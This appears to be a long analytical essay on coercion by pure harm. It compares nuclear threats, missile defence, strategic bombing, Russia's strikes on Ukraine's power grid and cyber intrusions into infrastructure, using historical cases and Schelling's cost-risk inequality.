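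Some historical evidence supports this view. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green argues that the Cold War balance was more delicate than Jervis believed. In his essay for Gavin's roundtable, Austin Long, who has written with Green about American efforts to track Soviet forces, describes what Soviet officials feared in the 1980s. The Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic weapons, yet an American intelligence review later judged the force "highly vulnerable" to a surprise attack. A Soviet adviser estimated in a memorandum that the land-based missiles could hit only 80 targets in retaliation, while Soviet planners thought they needed to hit 200.

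This is good evidence that Soviet officials were worried, but weaker evidence that the United States could have won. Brodie had estimated, on his narrow count, that fifty or fewer cities held the economic strength of either superpower. Eighty hits would probably have been the worst disaster in American history, even though not every target was a city. The more serious danger for Moscow was that it might not retaliate at all. When Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982, Soviet officers were unsure who had the authority to order a nuclear launch.

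American spending also suggests that officials did not fully accept Jervis's argument. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that after signing the arms control treaties of 1972 the United States spent enormous sums on accurate missiles suited to counterforce. The Soviet archives show a similar reluctance. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found that neither superpower ever settled on the view that it would have to live with mutual vulnerability. But governments can spend money on things that don't work, and Gavin gives another reason for the spending. The United States had promised to protect West Germany, and its promise to use nuclear weapons first was hard to believe if the Soviet Union could always destroy American cities in return.

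Lieber and Press accept that rich countries can keep their forces safe, at considerable cost and effort. Glaser accepts that good enough technology could overcome the retaliator's advantages, and that Jervis's conclusions do not fully apply where one side has only a small or vulnerable arsenal. They disagree more about how hard the great powers will have to work to protect their forces, and whether it makes sense for them to target each other's weapons at all. Glaser thinks a government might reasonably protect its own forces and leave the enemy's alone if the most it could gain from targeting them was to be hurt somewhat less badly.

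Whether Schelling's third premise holds depends mainly on whether a state is strong or weak. Russia can hurt the United States whatever happens to its army. China probably can too. Milne's calculations suggested in 2017 that the United States might still be able to reduce the damage under some conditions, but China has been adding warheads since. A poor country with a few dozen missiles must first hide them from an enemy with much better sensors.

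Evidence on present-day arsenals still comes mostly from calculations based on public information, because no government has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy. The closest thing to a test came in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack long-range bombers parked in the open. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft, some of them types that can carry nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter had warned of roughly this kind of attack. But it did not hit Russia's missile silos or submarines, and so left Russia's ability to retaliate almost unchanged.

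### What missile defence adds

Jervis wrote in 1989 that a shield able to protect a society from nuclear attack was "impossible in this century if not forever". The United States is trying again to build one. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. Earlier administrations had designed homeland defences mainly against small arsenals such as North Korea's. The new system, called Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost about $175 billion, be ready before he left office, and stop nearly every missile.

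An interceptor in low orbit passes over a launch site in minutes and spends most of its time elsewhere, so the defender needs many in orbit for each missile it hopes to hit just after launch. The attacker can respond by building more missiles or firing them all at once. In the 1960s the Soviet Union put immense resources into a missile defence called Galosh, which few American experts expected to work. Both superpowers learned to put several warheads on one missile, which gave defenders far more to stop.

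A missile defence matters much more if its owner has struck first. Suppose it stops 95 per cent of the warheads that arrive. If the enemy launches 700, 35 get through, which would be a catastrophe. If a counterforce attack has first destroyed all but 3 per cent of them, 21 are left and about one gets through. The difference could be larger still, because a defence that 700 warheads would overwhelm might cope with 21. A rival may therefore see a missile defence as part of a plan to attack, whatever its builders intend. Soviet leaders worried about Reagan's proposed defence for this reason in the 1980s, and considered weapons that could go under it. One of these eventually became the nuclear-powered torpedo that Vladimir Putin revealed in 2018.

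Powell, in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks whether a defence could protect the United States against nuclear blackmail by a small hostile state. The answer depends on more than interception rates, because a government that feels safer may take more risks. If a defence halves the chance of losing a city in a war, but makes the president willing to run three times the risk of war, the country is in more danger than before.

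### Defying a threat one hopes to defeat

Wirtz borrows the idea of contestability from the political scientist Richard Harknett. A threat is contestable if the victim can hope to stop the other side from carrying it out. Conventional threats are nearly always contestable. Hitler attacked in the west in 1940 once he believed that fast armoured columns would defeat France and Britain before they could wear Germany down. Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that he did not fear a war, because Americans would not accept 10,000 casualties a day. Saddam's case is partly about American will, but he could doubt it only because he expected his army to inflict heavy casualties.

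Wirtz considers nuclear threats largely uncontestable, since a single weapon that gets through makes the rest of the defence pointless. His argument holds for a large, well-protected arsenal. But if the weapons are few and easy to find, the threatened state can hope to destroy them first, which makes the threat contestable.

Even then, the threat may work. The inequality from Schelling's argument was *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*. If the cost of complying (*C*) is 50, the harm (*H*) is 1,000 and *q* is zero, the victim should give in when he sees more than a 5 per cent chance of the harm. In the 0.6-warhead case, the chance was about 45 per cent. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports that optimists about deterrence reason in much this way and expect even a vulnerable arsenal to have a large deterrent effect.

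The optimists' case is strongest when the victim has a tolerable alternative to attacking. Wohlstetter stressed that a government compares risks. If its leaders believe the enemy is about to strike anyway, they are choosing between 0.6 warheads and the twenty that would land if the enemy fired all 100 first, not between 0.6 and none. Striking first may then look safer. The leaders may also trust their officers' estimates too readily, since nobody can rehearse a disarming attack.

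A vulnerable arsenal is also dangerous for its owner. Schelling's coercer keeps the power to hurt in reserve and uses it only if the victim refuses to comply. A government that expects to lose its missiles within the hour cannot wait for the victim's answer. It may fire early, or arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. The Soviet Union did the latter with Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that leaders could switch on in a crisis. Under certain conditions, it would then permit a launch without further orders from them.

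## What hurting without victory has obtained

A government can own missiles that would survive any attack and still get nothing by threatening to use them. *The Diplomacy of Violence* gives a small example from Cyprus, where for many years Greeks and Turks could hurt each other indefinitely, but neither side could quite take what it wanted or protect itself by force. Coercers have generally had much less success than their weapons' destructive power might suggest.

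### What the victim has to believe

For coercion to work, the victim has to know what the coercer wants and the inequality *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H* has to hold, but the coercer can only guess at the values of its terms. Schelling writes that a coercer needs to know what the adversary treasures and what scares him. Biddle warns that a stake that looks limited to the coercer may not look limited to the victim. In the 1960s the United States tried to coerce North Vietnam, but North Vietnam ended up coercing it by making victory require greater sacrifices than Americans would accept.

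Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A government that gives in to a deterrent threat carries on doing nothing, and can say it never meant to act. To give in to a compellent threat, it has to do something, often in public, and it may then expect another demand. What it would lose to those later demands belongs in *C*. Biddle also notes that in compellence the coercer typically keeps up the punishment until the victim acts. Because the victim is already suffering, *p* is close to 1, and its decision depends heavily on *q*, its estimate of the chance that the suffering will continue after it complies. She cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and concluded that compellence works only about 35 per cent of the time.

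### When carrying out the threat would be ruinous

Schelling compares threatening pure damage to trying to drive through an intersection first. The driver has to hope that the other driver sees him and values his own car, because a collision would damage both cars.

Two nuclear states are in much the same position, and Powell calls the result the credibility problem. If both arsenals would survive a first strike, a government that carried out its threat would get its own country destroyed, so the victim has good reason to think it won't. Unlike the victim of a contestable threat, he knows he couldn't stop the attack, but he doubts that anyone would order it. The prospect of retaliation lowers *p* without reducing *H*.

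A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still threaten one by making it more likely, for example by putting its forces on alert or moving missiles closer to the enemy. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The dispute then becomes a test of which side will run the greater risk.

Suppose the coercer's actions create a risk *r* of war, and the victim will give in if war doesn't break out. The coercer gains *G* if the victim gives in and loses *D* if there is a war. He does better to run the risk than to back down as long as (1 − *r*)*G* > *rD*, that is, *r* < *G*/(*G* + *D*). If the victim trusts the coercer to stop, he should give in once *r* is greater than *C*/*H*.

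If the concession is worth 50 to each side and each would lose 1,000 in a war, the victim will yield only when the risk of war is above 5 per cent. But the coercer will accept a risk of at most 4.8 per cent (50/1,050), so the threat narrowly fails. If the coercer wants the concession twice as much, he will accept a risk of up to 9.1 per cent (100/1,100), and the threat can work. Halving his losses in a war has the same effect, since 50/550 is also 9.1 per cent. Political scientists disagree about whether a larger arsenal gives its owner the advantage of smaller losses, or whether both sides would lose so much that the difference hardly matters.

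### Japan in August 1945

Japan, the only country to suffer a nuclear attack, surrendered nine days after the first bomb. Schelling calls the two bombs "the great exception" in a war that armies otherwise decided by strength. He thinks the political target at Hiroshima was "the survivors in Tokyo", because the bomb was meant to threaten more such attacks.

The American nuclear threat was credible because Japan could not retaliate against American cities and had just seen the threat carried out. The threat was also new. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, stress that Japan's leaders had not allowed for such a weapon when they decided to fight on, so it could change their calculation.

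But by then Japan had lost control of the sea and air around it, and the American blockade was cutting off its food and fuel. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Some historians consider this far too confident. The order of events makes the bombs' effect even harder to isolate. The first fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, the Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, and Soviet troops invaded Manchuria a few hours before the second fell on Nagasaki on 9 August.

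Historians who emphasize the bombs can cite Emperor Hirohito's surrender broadcast, which mentioned "a new and most cruel bomb," and the postwar testimony of Kantaro Suzuki, the prime minister. Suzuki told American interviewers that the Supreme War Council had not believed air attack alone could beat Japan. He said the council had planned to fight one decisive battle against the invaders on the beaches, but concluded after the bomb fell that the Americans did not need to land. If Suzuki was right, his account comes very close to Schelling's claim. Japan still had some two million soldiers in the home islands, but they had become almost irrelevant to whether its people would survive. However, Suzuki had a motive to say this, because surrendering to a miraculous weapon was less humiliating than admitting that the war had been lost for a year.

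Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Tokyo had been asking Moscow to mediate in the hope of better terms, and the Soviet declaration of war ended that hope. When Hirohito addressed his soldiers on 17 August, he gave Soviet entry as a reason for surrender and did not mention the bomb. This fits Hasegawa's view, but Hirohito may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade an army facing Soviet troops.

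The third explanation is that Japan's leaders lost faith in their military plan. The plan was to inflict such heavy losses on the first landing, which they correctly expected in Kyushu, that Washington would offer a compromise. Robert Pape, a political scientist who studies air power, argued in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that the blockade and the rapid collapse of the Japanese army in Manchuria convinced them the plan would fail. On his account, Japan surrendered because it could no longer defend itself, and the suffering of its civilians mattered much less.

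These explanations overlap, since the bomb could also have convinced the leaders that a battle in Kyushu was pointless. The council was still divided on the night of 9 August, after both bombs and the Soviet attack. Three members would accept the Allied terms if the emperor could keep his throne, and the other three wanted further conditions. Hirohito then sided with the first group. The Americans did not promise in their reply that he could stay, but they left Japan's eventual form of government to the Japanese people, which made it somewhat easier for Japan to comply.

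The bombs most likely hastened the surrender of Japan, which was already close to defeat and could not hit back. Japan's case is therefore a poor guide to threats against a country that can retaliate.

### Nuclear states in later disputes

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nuclear-armed governments have often made demands backed by threats of force. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether these demands succeed more often than those of other governments. They used a list of 210 compellent threats between states from 1918 to 2001. Some threats came from several countries together, so the list produced 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

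| | Challenger with the nuclear capability described | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Success rate, only the challenger has them | 16% | 33% |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Predicted success against non-nuclear targets | 24% | 40% |

The nuclear states did worse on every measure. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was not statistically significant, so they don't conclude that nuclear weapons are a handicap. Nuclear states had only ten successes, and six more would have brought them level with everyone else. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear weapons give a state a large advantage whenever it makes a demand.

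Many of the failures concerned things the target could easily have given up. The United States failed to get North Korea to release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to free the embassy hostages in 1979, by making threats. In 1982 Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands despite British threats, and Britain had to retake them. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that nuclear weapons are no use for rescuing hostages or taking an island intact. Using them would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and the survival of the country making the threat is rarely at stake in such disputes. Leaders could still try to raise the risk of war, but they dislike losing control. Nuclear challengers made some show of force in 78 per cent of cases, hardly more than the 74 per cent for non-nuclear challengers.

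Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a very different conclusion. He examined 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. In his theory, superiority reduces what a state expects to lose in a nuclear war, so the state can run a greater risk of one. This is the effect of halving *D* in the example above.

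Each side thinks the other's data are bad. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) criticized an earlier article by Sechser and Fuhrmann that used the same list of threats. In the article's main results, almost nothing except a show of force predicted success, and in some versions of the analysis weaker armies seemed to do better. Kroenig thought results that strange meant something was wrong with the list. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The database treats the 1964 Congo hostage crisis as an American victory over the Soviet Union, for example, although Washington demanded nothing from Moscow. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for coercion, even though Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the coalition had to drive its army out of Kuwait.

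*Survivability Not Superiority*, a reanalysis of Kroenig's study, found his result "extremely unrobust", because reasonable changes to the model or to the classification of cases make it disappear. Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates have a weakness too, which another post on Duck of Minerva illustrates with invented numbers. If strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and half of each group succeed, their success rates are equal but the strong states get three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann did check whether nuclear states fight over bigger issues, and found that only 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 per cent for other states. This doesn't settle the matter, because one demand for territory can be much larger than another.

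Downes and Glaser have a more basic objection, that most of the cases on either list had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found only ten demands since 1945, in nine disputes, that came with an explicit or tacit threat to use nuclear weapons. Three plausibly succeeded. The first was against Japan. The second came in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both superpowers got part of what they wanted. In the third, in 1969, the Soviet Union pressed China to negotiate over their border, and China eventually agreed. Sechser and Fuhrmann count that demand as a failure under their strict rule, because China complied only after some fighting, although elsewhere in their book they accept it as a feeble success.

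Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, attribute the mixed results to how the disputes begin. A government that fears its opponent's arsenal will usually avoid a confrontation or back out early. Those that stay in are determined, so the size of the arsenals becomes a poor predictor of who will win. This doesn't apply to surprise threats, because the victim has had no chance to back out. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that nuclear crises don't all work the same way, which would explain why studies have found no effect, a limited one or a substantial one depending on their methods.

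Ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but nuclear weapons probably have not let their owners get whatever they demand. None of these studies measures how well the weapons deter attack, which is why most governments that have them keep them.

### Bombing and blackouts

Conventional bombing has been tried more often, and the evidence on it is less divided. Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) covers 33 air campaigns, from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. It distinguishes punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will give in, from denial, which convinces a government that its military plan will fail. Punishment with conventional bombs almost never worked, and most of the successes came from denial. Governments fighting over something they care about will let their people suffer a great deal, and people under bombardment tend to blame the enemy or become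 too preoccupied with survival to rebel. Pape made an exception for nuclear weapons, which he thought could do more harm than almost any victim would bear.

Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the argument statistically in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), using cases from 1917 to 1999. They found that coercion succeeded more often when the target's military forces were vulnerable, but detected no effect from the vulnerability of its civilians. Both studies rely on judgements about what made a government give in, and the Japanese case shows how uncertain those can be. Still, the results fit the bombing of Germany, where miserable civilians had no way to make Hitler stop.

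Serbia in 1999 is the most awkward case for them. NATO bombed it for 78 days to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo. On 2 May NATO aircraft cut off power to most of the country by scattering conductive graphite fibres over electrical equipment. They later bombed the grid with explosives. Milosevic gave in that June, though his army in Kosovo was still largely intact. He may have been worried about public anger over the blackouts, but Russia had also stopped supporting him and NATO was talking about a ground invasion. The demand was limited, since he could give up control of Kosovo and remain in power in Belgrade. NATO was also so much stronger than Serbia that the case fits Schelling's older rule for unequal opponents.

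### Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power system

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid is a much harsher test. Hackers working for Russian military intelligence had briefly cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but the sustained attack began on 10 October 2022, eight months into the full-scale invasion. Russia had failed to take Kyiv, and the Ukrainian army was recovering territory. Missiles and long-range drones flew over the Ukrainian army to hit power stations and high-voltage substations.

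Within a month, about 4 million people in 14 regions were without power, according to President Zelenskyy (DW, 8 November). By late November, the attacks had left millions without light, water or heating for hours or days at a time in freezing weather (Cyprus Mail, 2022). Ukraine opened emergency points in schools, post offices and local government buildings where people could get electricity, water and internet access.

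In 2024 Russia concentrated on Ukraine's power stations. United Nations human rights monitors, cited in *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), recorded nine waves of attacks between 22 March and 31 August, which hit energy facilities in 20 of the 24 regions that Ukraine's government controlled. The monitors reported that Ukraine had lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what it needs in winter. By June, 73 per cent of its thermal generating units were out of operation. Even in summer, some cities had no electricity for 12 hours or more a day, which disrupted water supplies, hospitals and schools.

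At least 18 civilians died near these strikes and 84 were injured. That is far fewer than in the German cities bombed in 1943, although it leaves out later deaths from the cold or a failed hospital generator. By hitting transformers and turbines, Russia could make life miserable across a country of more than 30 million people with much less explosive than it takes to wreck whole cities. But this damage is easier to repair than that of a burned city, so Russia has had to keep attacking.

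Russia was still striking Ukraine's energy system in late 2026, the fifth winter of the campaign. At the start of September, Ukraine's plans for protecting heat, water and railways were only 47 per cent complete, according to *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* (Helme, 2026). On the night of 13 October, missiles and drones badly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. Attacks in early November cut off another 600,000 in the Dnipropetrovsk region alone, according to *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity* (RFE/RL). Russia was now hitting some places again before crews could finish repairs, according to *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026).

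By 21 November the energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector since September, and most regions had scheduled power cuts. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes an elderly woman in Kyiv who had electricity for only a few hours a day. When the power went out, her building also lost heating, gas and water.

In November 2022 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the blackouts in Ukraine as a consequence of Kyiv's refusal to negotiate, according to The Moscow Times' *Civilians Suffering as a 'Consequence' of Kyiv's Refusal to Negotiate* (2022). A week later, on 24 November, he said that Ukraine's leaders could meet Russia's demands and so "stop all possible suffering of the civilian population", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kremlin openly blackmailing Ukraine* (2022). He also denied that Russia was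 aiming at civilians, but he was offering relief in exchange for compliance, which is coercion in Schelling's sense.

The problem was Russia's conditions, which OSW (2022), a Polish research institute, lists as recognition of the territory Russia had annexed and the "demilitarisation" of Ukraine. The first made *C* very large, and the second undermined the assurance, because a disarmed Ukraine would be even less able to stop another Russian attack. Suppose Ukrainians put the harm of the strikes at 100 and regarded it as certain if they refused, but thought there was a 60 per cent chance of suffering as much after disarming. The strikes could then extract a concession worth at most 40, but Russia was asking for a large part of the country and the means of defending the rest.

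Four years later Ukraine was still fighting. Global Rift concludes that the campaign has never achieved its apparent aim of breaking the country's will. Exhaustion from the blackouts may still affect the terms on which the war ends, but it would be hard to separate that effect from the effect of losses at the front, as it was with the blockade of Germany.

Coercion may also be only part of the strikes' purpose. Peskov said Russia was striking targets connected with Ukraine's military potential, and arms factories and railways do need electricity. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a military analyst quoted by ABC News, thinks the aim is "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". If so, Russia could benefit even if Kyiv never concedes, because the strikes force Ukraine to spend money on repairs and to use air-defence missiles it could otherwise use at the front.

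The strikes have also had bad consequences for Russia. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over the first winter's attacks, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov. Ukraine has retaliated by attacking Russian oil refineries, and Zelenskyy said in November 2026 that Ukraine had disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity. In early December Russia's energy minister called the power grid stable but listed mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment for use if power plants failed (Stanovych 2026, *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*).

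Ukraine's ability to hit back has not protected its grid. In March 2025, under American pressure, Russia and Ukraine agreed only to a 30-day pause in attacks on each other's energy facilities. Each accused the other of breaking it, and the attacks continued after it expired.

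## Network access to infrastructure compared with the bomb

Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine nearly seven years before Russian missiles began breaking the country's power stations. They had infrastructure access, which means enough of a foothold in the computer systems that run power, water, fuel, transport or communications to disrupt them. If such access met the four conditions of reach, weight, survivability and control, a government or even a gang could hurt a whole society without beating its army, as a nuclear power can.

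People have predicted something like this since the 1990s. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), compares the early predictions with Douhet's hopes for the bomber. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor". The political scientist Erik Gartzke replied in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that people who gave such warnings had thought hard about what hackers could do but not about what anyone would gain by doing it.

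### Is breaking in a small victory?

Reach is the condition that network access comes closest to meeting. In December 2015 the Ukrainian army was holding a line in the east, but this didn't stop hackers from getting into the networks of power companies hundreds of kilometres behind it. They still had to get past the companies' own security. According to Maschmeyer, intruders have to find a weakness in a system that somebody else designed, exploit it unnoticed, gain control of the right machines, and keep control long enough to do damage. Unlike a spy, who may be able to force a door if he can't talk his way into a building, a hacker can't use force on the logic of a program.

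Breaking into a network is therefore rather like winning a small military victory. The intruders have overcome the defenders, who can no longer shield the machines behind them. The intruders must also maintain their access, because the defenders may notice them and throw them out. A missile passes the defences in minutes, and its owner doesn't need to maintain access afterwards.

But the victory covers only one organization's network. The country's army is intact, and the power company in the next region may be as safe as before. The intruders have not really defeated the security staff either, who may not know that anyone is there. In Schelling's sense, the intruders have hurt, or can hurt, without winning. In this they resemble the Black Prince's raiders, who went round the French army, or the bombs Harold Urey imagined hidden in trunks at railway stations.

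A government that has built a missile can aim it at any city within range, but intruders must still win a separate contest for each target, unless they find one that many others depend on. If they try to shut down ten power companies at once and have an even chance of getting into each, they will get into five on average, but they have only about one chance in a thousand of getting into all ten. Reaching some target is much easier than reaching the particular set that would bring a country to a halt.

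Unlike armies, intruders can fight most of these small contests secretly in peacetime, and may have won them years before a crisis begins.

### Hours without power

The harm from known attacks has been modest by the standards of war.

| Attack | What people lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for about 230,000 people | Up to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Electricity in part of the city | 75 minutes |
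| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying almost half the East Coast's fuel | 5 days |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine, December 2023 | Mobile service for about 24 million subscribers | Up to several days |
| Poland, December 2025 | One plant's turbine, while customers kept their heat | Briefly |

In 2015 the hackers disconnected about thirty substations and deleted data to slow the repair. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. Maschmeyer calculates that the attack affected less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population and about 0.015 per cent of its daily energy consumption. He found no Ukrainian outlet that put the story on its front page.

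The attack on Kyiv a year later was more ambitious. Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, it cut off 203 megawatts, the average use of about 600,000 Ukrainian households. But most people were asleep, and the grid company, which had learned from the previous year's attack, restored all the power in an hour and a quarter. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, thought the attackers' program could have caused outages of a few days if they had used it on many sites at once. The program could also have left equipment open to lasting damage, but that part failed because the attackers made a mistake.

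The owner's response to an attack can matter more than the attack, as it did at Colonial Pipeline. In May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide locked data on the company's business computers and demanded money. The company itself shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. The gang then said that it wanted to make money, not to create problems for society.

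On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers targeted Poland's energy supply. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to deliberate arson. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with local grid operators but kept generating power. Even if all of them had stopped, the Polish power system would have remained stable. At a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, security software blocked an attempt to destroy the company's data.

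CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes another attack, at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the system that treated its water. The operators reacted quickly, and nobody lost heat. The shutdown was the campaign's most serious physical effect, but the public did not learn of it for more than seven months, so any list of such attacks is likely to be incomplete.

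In January 2026 much of Caracas went dark as American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have". It is unclear how much of the blackout came from hacking and how much from bombing.

None of these attacks comes close to what Russia's missiles have done to Ukraine.

### What a longer failure could do

Storms and accidents have caused much worse blackouts than hackers have. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. New York City lost power for up to 29 hours, and epidemiologists later estimated that about 90 more people died there than usual.

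In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas supplies in Texas. A University of Houston survey found that 69 per cent of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. An estimate based on deaths above the normal level was almost three times as high.

Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. A survey led by Harvard researchers found that, from the storm to the end of that year, households went an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water. About a third of the deaths it recorded after the storm involved delayed or interrupted medical care. The government's official count was 64 deaths until researchers at George Washington University estimated that there had been 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018.

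Multiplying the number of people by their hours without power gives a crude way to compare these cases.

| Outage | People affected | Time without power | Person-hours | Deaths | Person-hours per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | Up to 29 hours | 0.23 billion | About 90 | 2.6 million |
| Texas, 2021 | 20 million | 42 hours on average | 0.84 billion | 246 | 3.4 million |
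| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 6.7 billion | 2,975 | 2.2 million |

The rates are surprisingly close, partly by luck. The higher Texas estimate would give about one death for every 1.2 million person-hours without power, and the deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico include people killed by the weather. The 2015 blackout in western Ukraine came to at most 1.4 million person-hours, so at these rates it would probably have killed one person or nobody.

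If everyone in a country of 40 million lost power for 30 days, roughly 8,500 to 13,000 people would die at the rates in the table. That would be a national catastrophe, but with far fewer deaths than the 80,000 or more in Tokyo on one night in March 1945.

The true figure for such a blackout could be much higher, because Texas and Puerto Rico both received help from places that still had power. If a whole country went dark, hospitals would run out of fuel for their generators, and water and food supplies would start to fail everywhere at once. The most extreme well-known estimate comes from William Graham, who chaired a US congressional commission on electromagnetic attack. He told a House committee in 2008 that an America without its infrastructure might support only about 30 million people, as a mostly rural economy. His estimate assumes almost nothing gets repaired for a very long time,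 and he said there was no experience to base it on.

Hackers' ability to cause a blackout lasting weeks depends mainly on whether they can break equipment as well as switch it off. They sometimes can. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. If hackers broke a large power transformer, replacing it could take a year or more. But Stuxnet took about five years to develop and attacked one site. A national blackout would require similar damage at many sites, faster than crews could repair it.

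Even then, most of the deaths would come gradually, which makes a long blackout more like the blockade of Germany than the bomb. The government would have days or weeks to bring in generators, ration fuel and decide what to do about whoever was responsible.

### A threat the victim can remove

Power companies can't do much about a missile on another continent, but they can remove an intruder from their own computers. Maschmeyer argues that this is why intrusions usually fail once they are discovered. Every Ukrainian company hit in 2015 had found signs of the intruders months earlier, but none acted, and he attributes the attackers' success mainly to luck. At the large Polish plant, suspicious activity began nine months before the attack.

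Removing an intruder's access also carries little risk. A company can clean its own network in peacetime without attacking anyone, and it can try again the next day if it missed something. A government that tries to destroy an enemy's missiles starts a war, and may lose cities if it misses any.

Gartzke thinks this ruins network access as a threat. Suppose a foreign power can disable another country's mobile phones. If it says so without proof, it could easily be bluffing, but any proof would show the other country where to look. He calls such capabilities "use and lose", and contrasts them with American stealth aircraft, which other countries learned about in some detail but for years could do little to counter.

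In the inequality *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*, Gartzke's argument is about *p*, the chance of harm as the victim sees it. Suppose the victim at first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real. Proof that the coercer has access raises that to near certainty, but if it also gives the victim a 90 per cent chance of removing the access in time, *p* falls to about 10 per cent, and the coercer would have done better to withhold the proof.

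The case of Volt Typhoon only partly supports this argument. In February 2024 American agencies announced that this group, which they say works for the Chinese state, had got into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies saw little value for spying in many of the targets, and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a major crisis or war. China denies any involvement.

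*Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) discusses an American intelligence assessment that China would "almost certainly consider" such attacks if it thought war was imminent. Their purpose would be to slow American decisions, cause panic and hinder troop movements. Of these aims, only causing panic depends on hurting civilians. An attack that delayed troops at a port would be closer to brute force.

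Five years of undetected access shows that discovery is far from automatic. Once the Americans discovered the group, they began removing it and told everyone else how to look for it, but they could not be sure of finding every foothold. If a group has 100 footholds and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, ten remain on average. If the searches are independent, the chance that none remains is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. A large missile force is hard to destroy completely for the same reason.

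It is less useful to an intruder, partly because the searches are not really independent. Defenders who learn how a group hides in one network can look for the same signs in the others. A surviving foothold may also do much less damage than a surviving warhead, which can destroy a city. Dragos found that Volt Typhoon had spent more than 300 days in the network of a Littleton, Massachusetts, utility that serves two small towns.

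The group was still useful as a threat after it was discovered. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the intrusions. The Americans present took the remarks as an admission and a warning about support for Taiwan. If the Americans were right, Beijing did not need to prove that it had the access, because Washington had already said so publicly. It was unclear how much of that access remained.

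An intruder who expects to lose access soon also has a reason to use it early. Governments with vulnerable missiles face the same pressure, though with far more at stake.

### Speed, intensity and control

Intruders can easily withhold the harm, but they may struggle to inflict it when they choose or to stop it. Maschmeyer's theory explains why. He argues that intruders want speed, intensity and control, but that these goals conflict. Speed means a short time from starting work to having an effect, intensity means severe effects on many targets, and control means control over both the target system and what happens to it.

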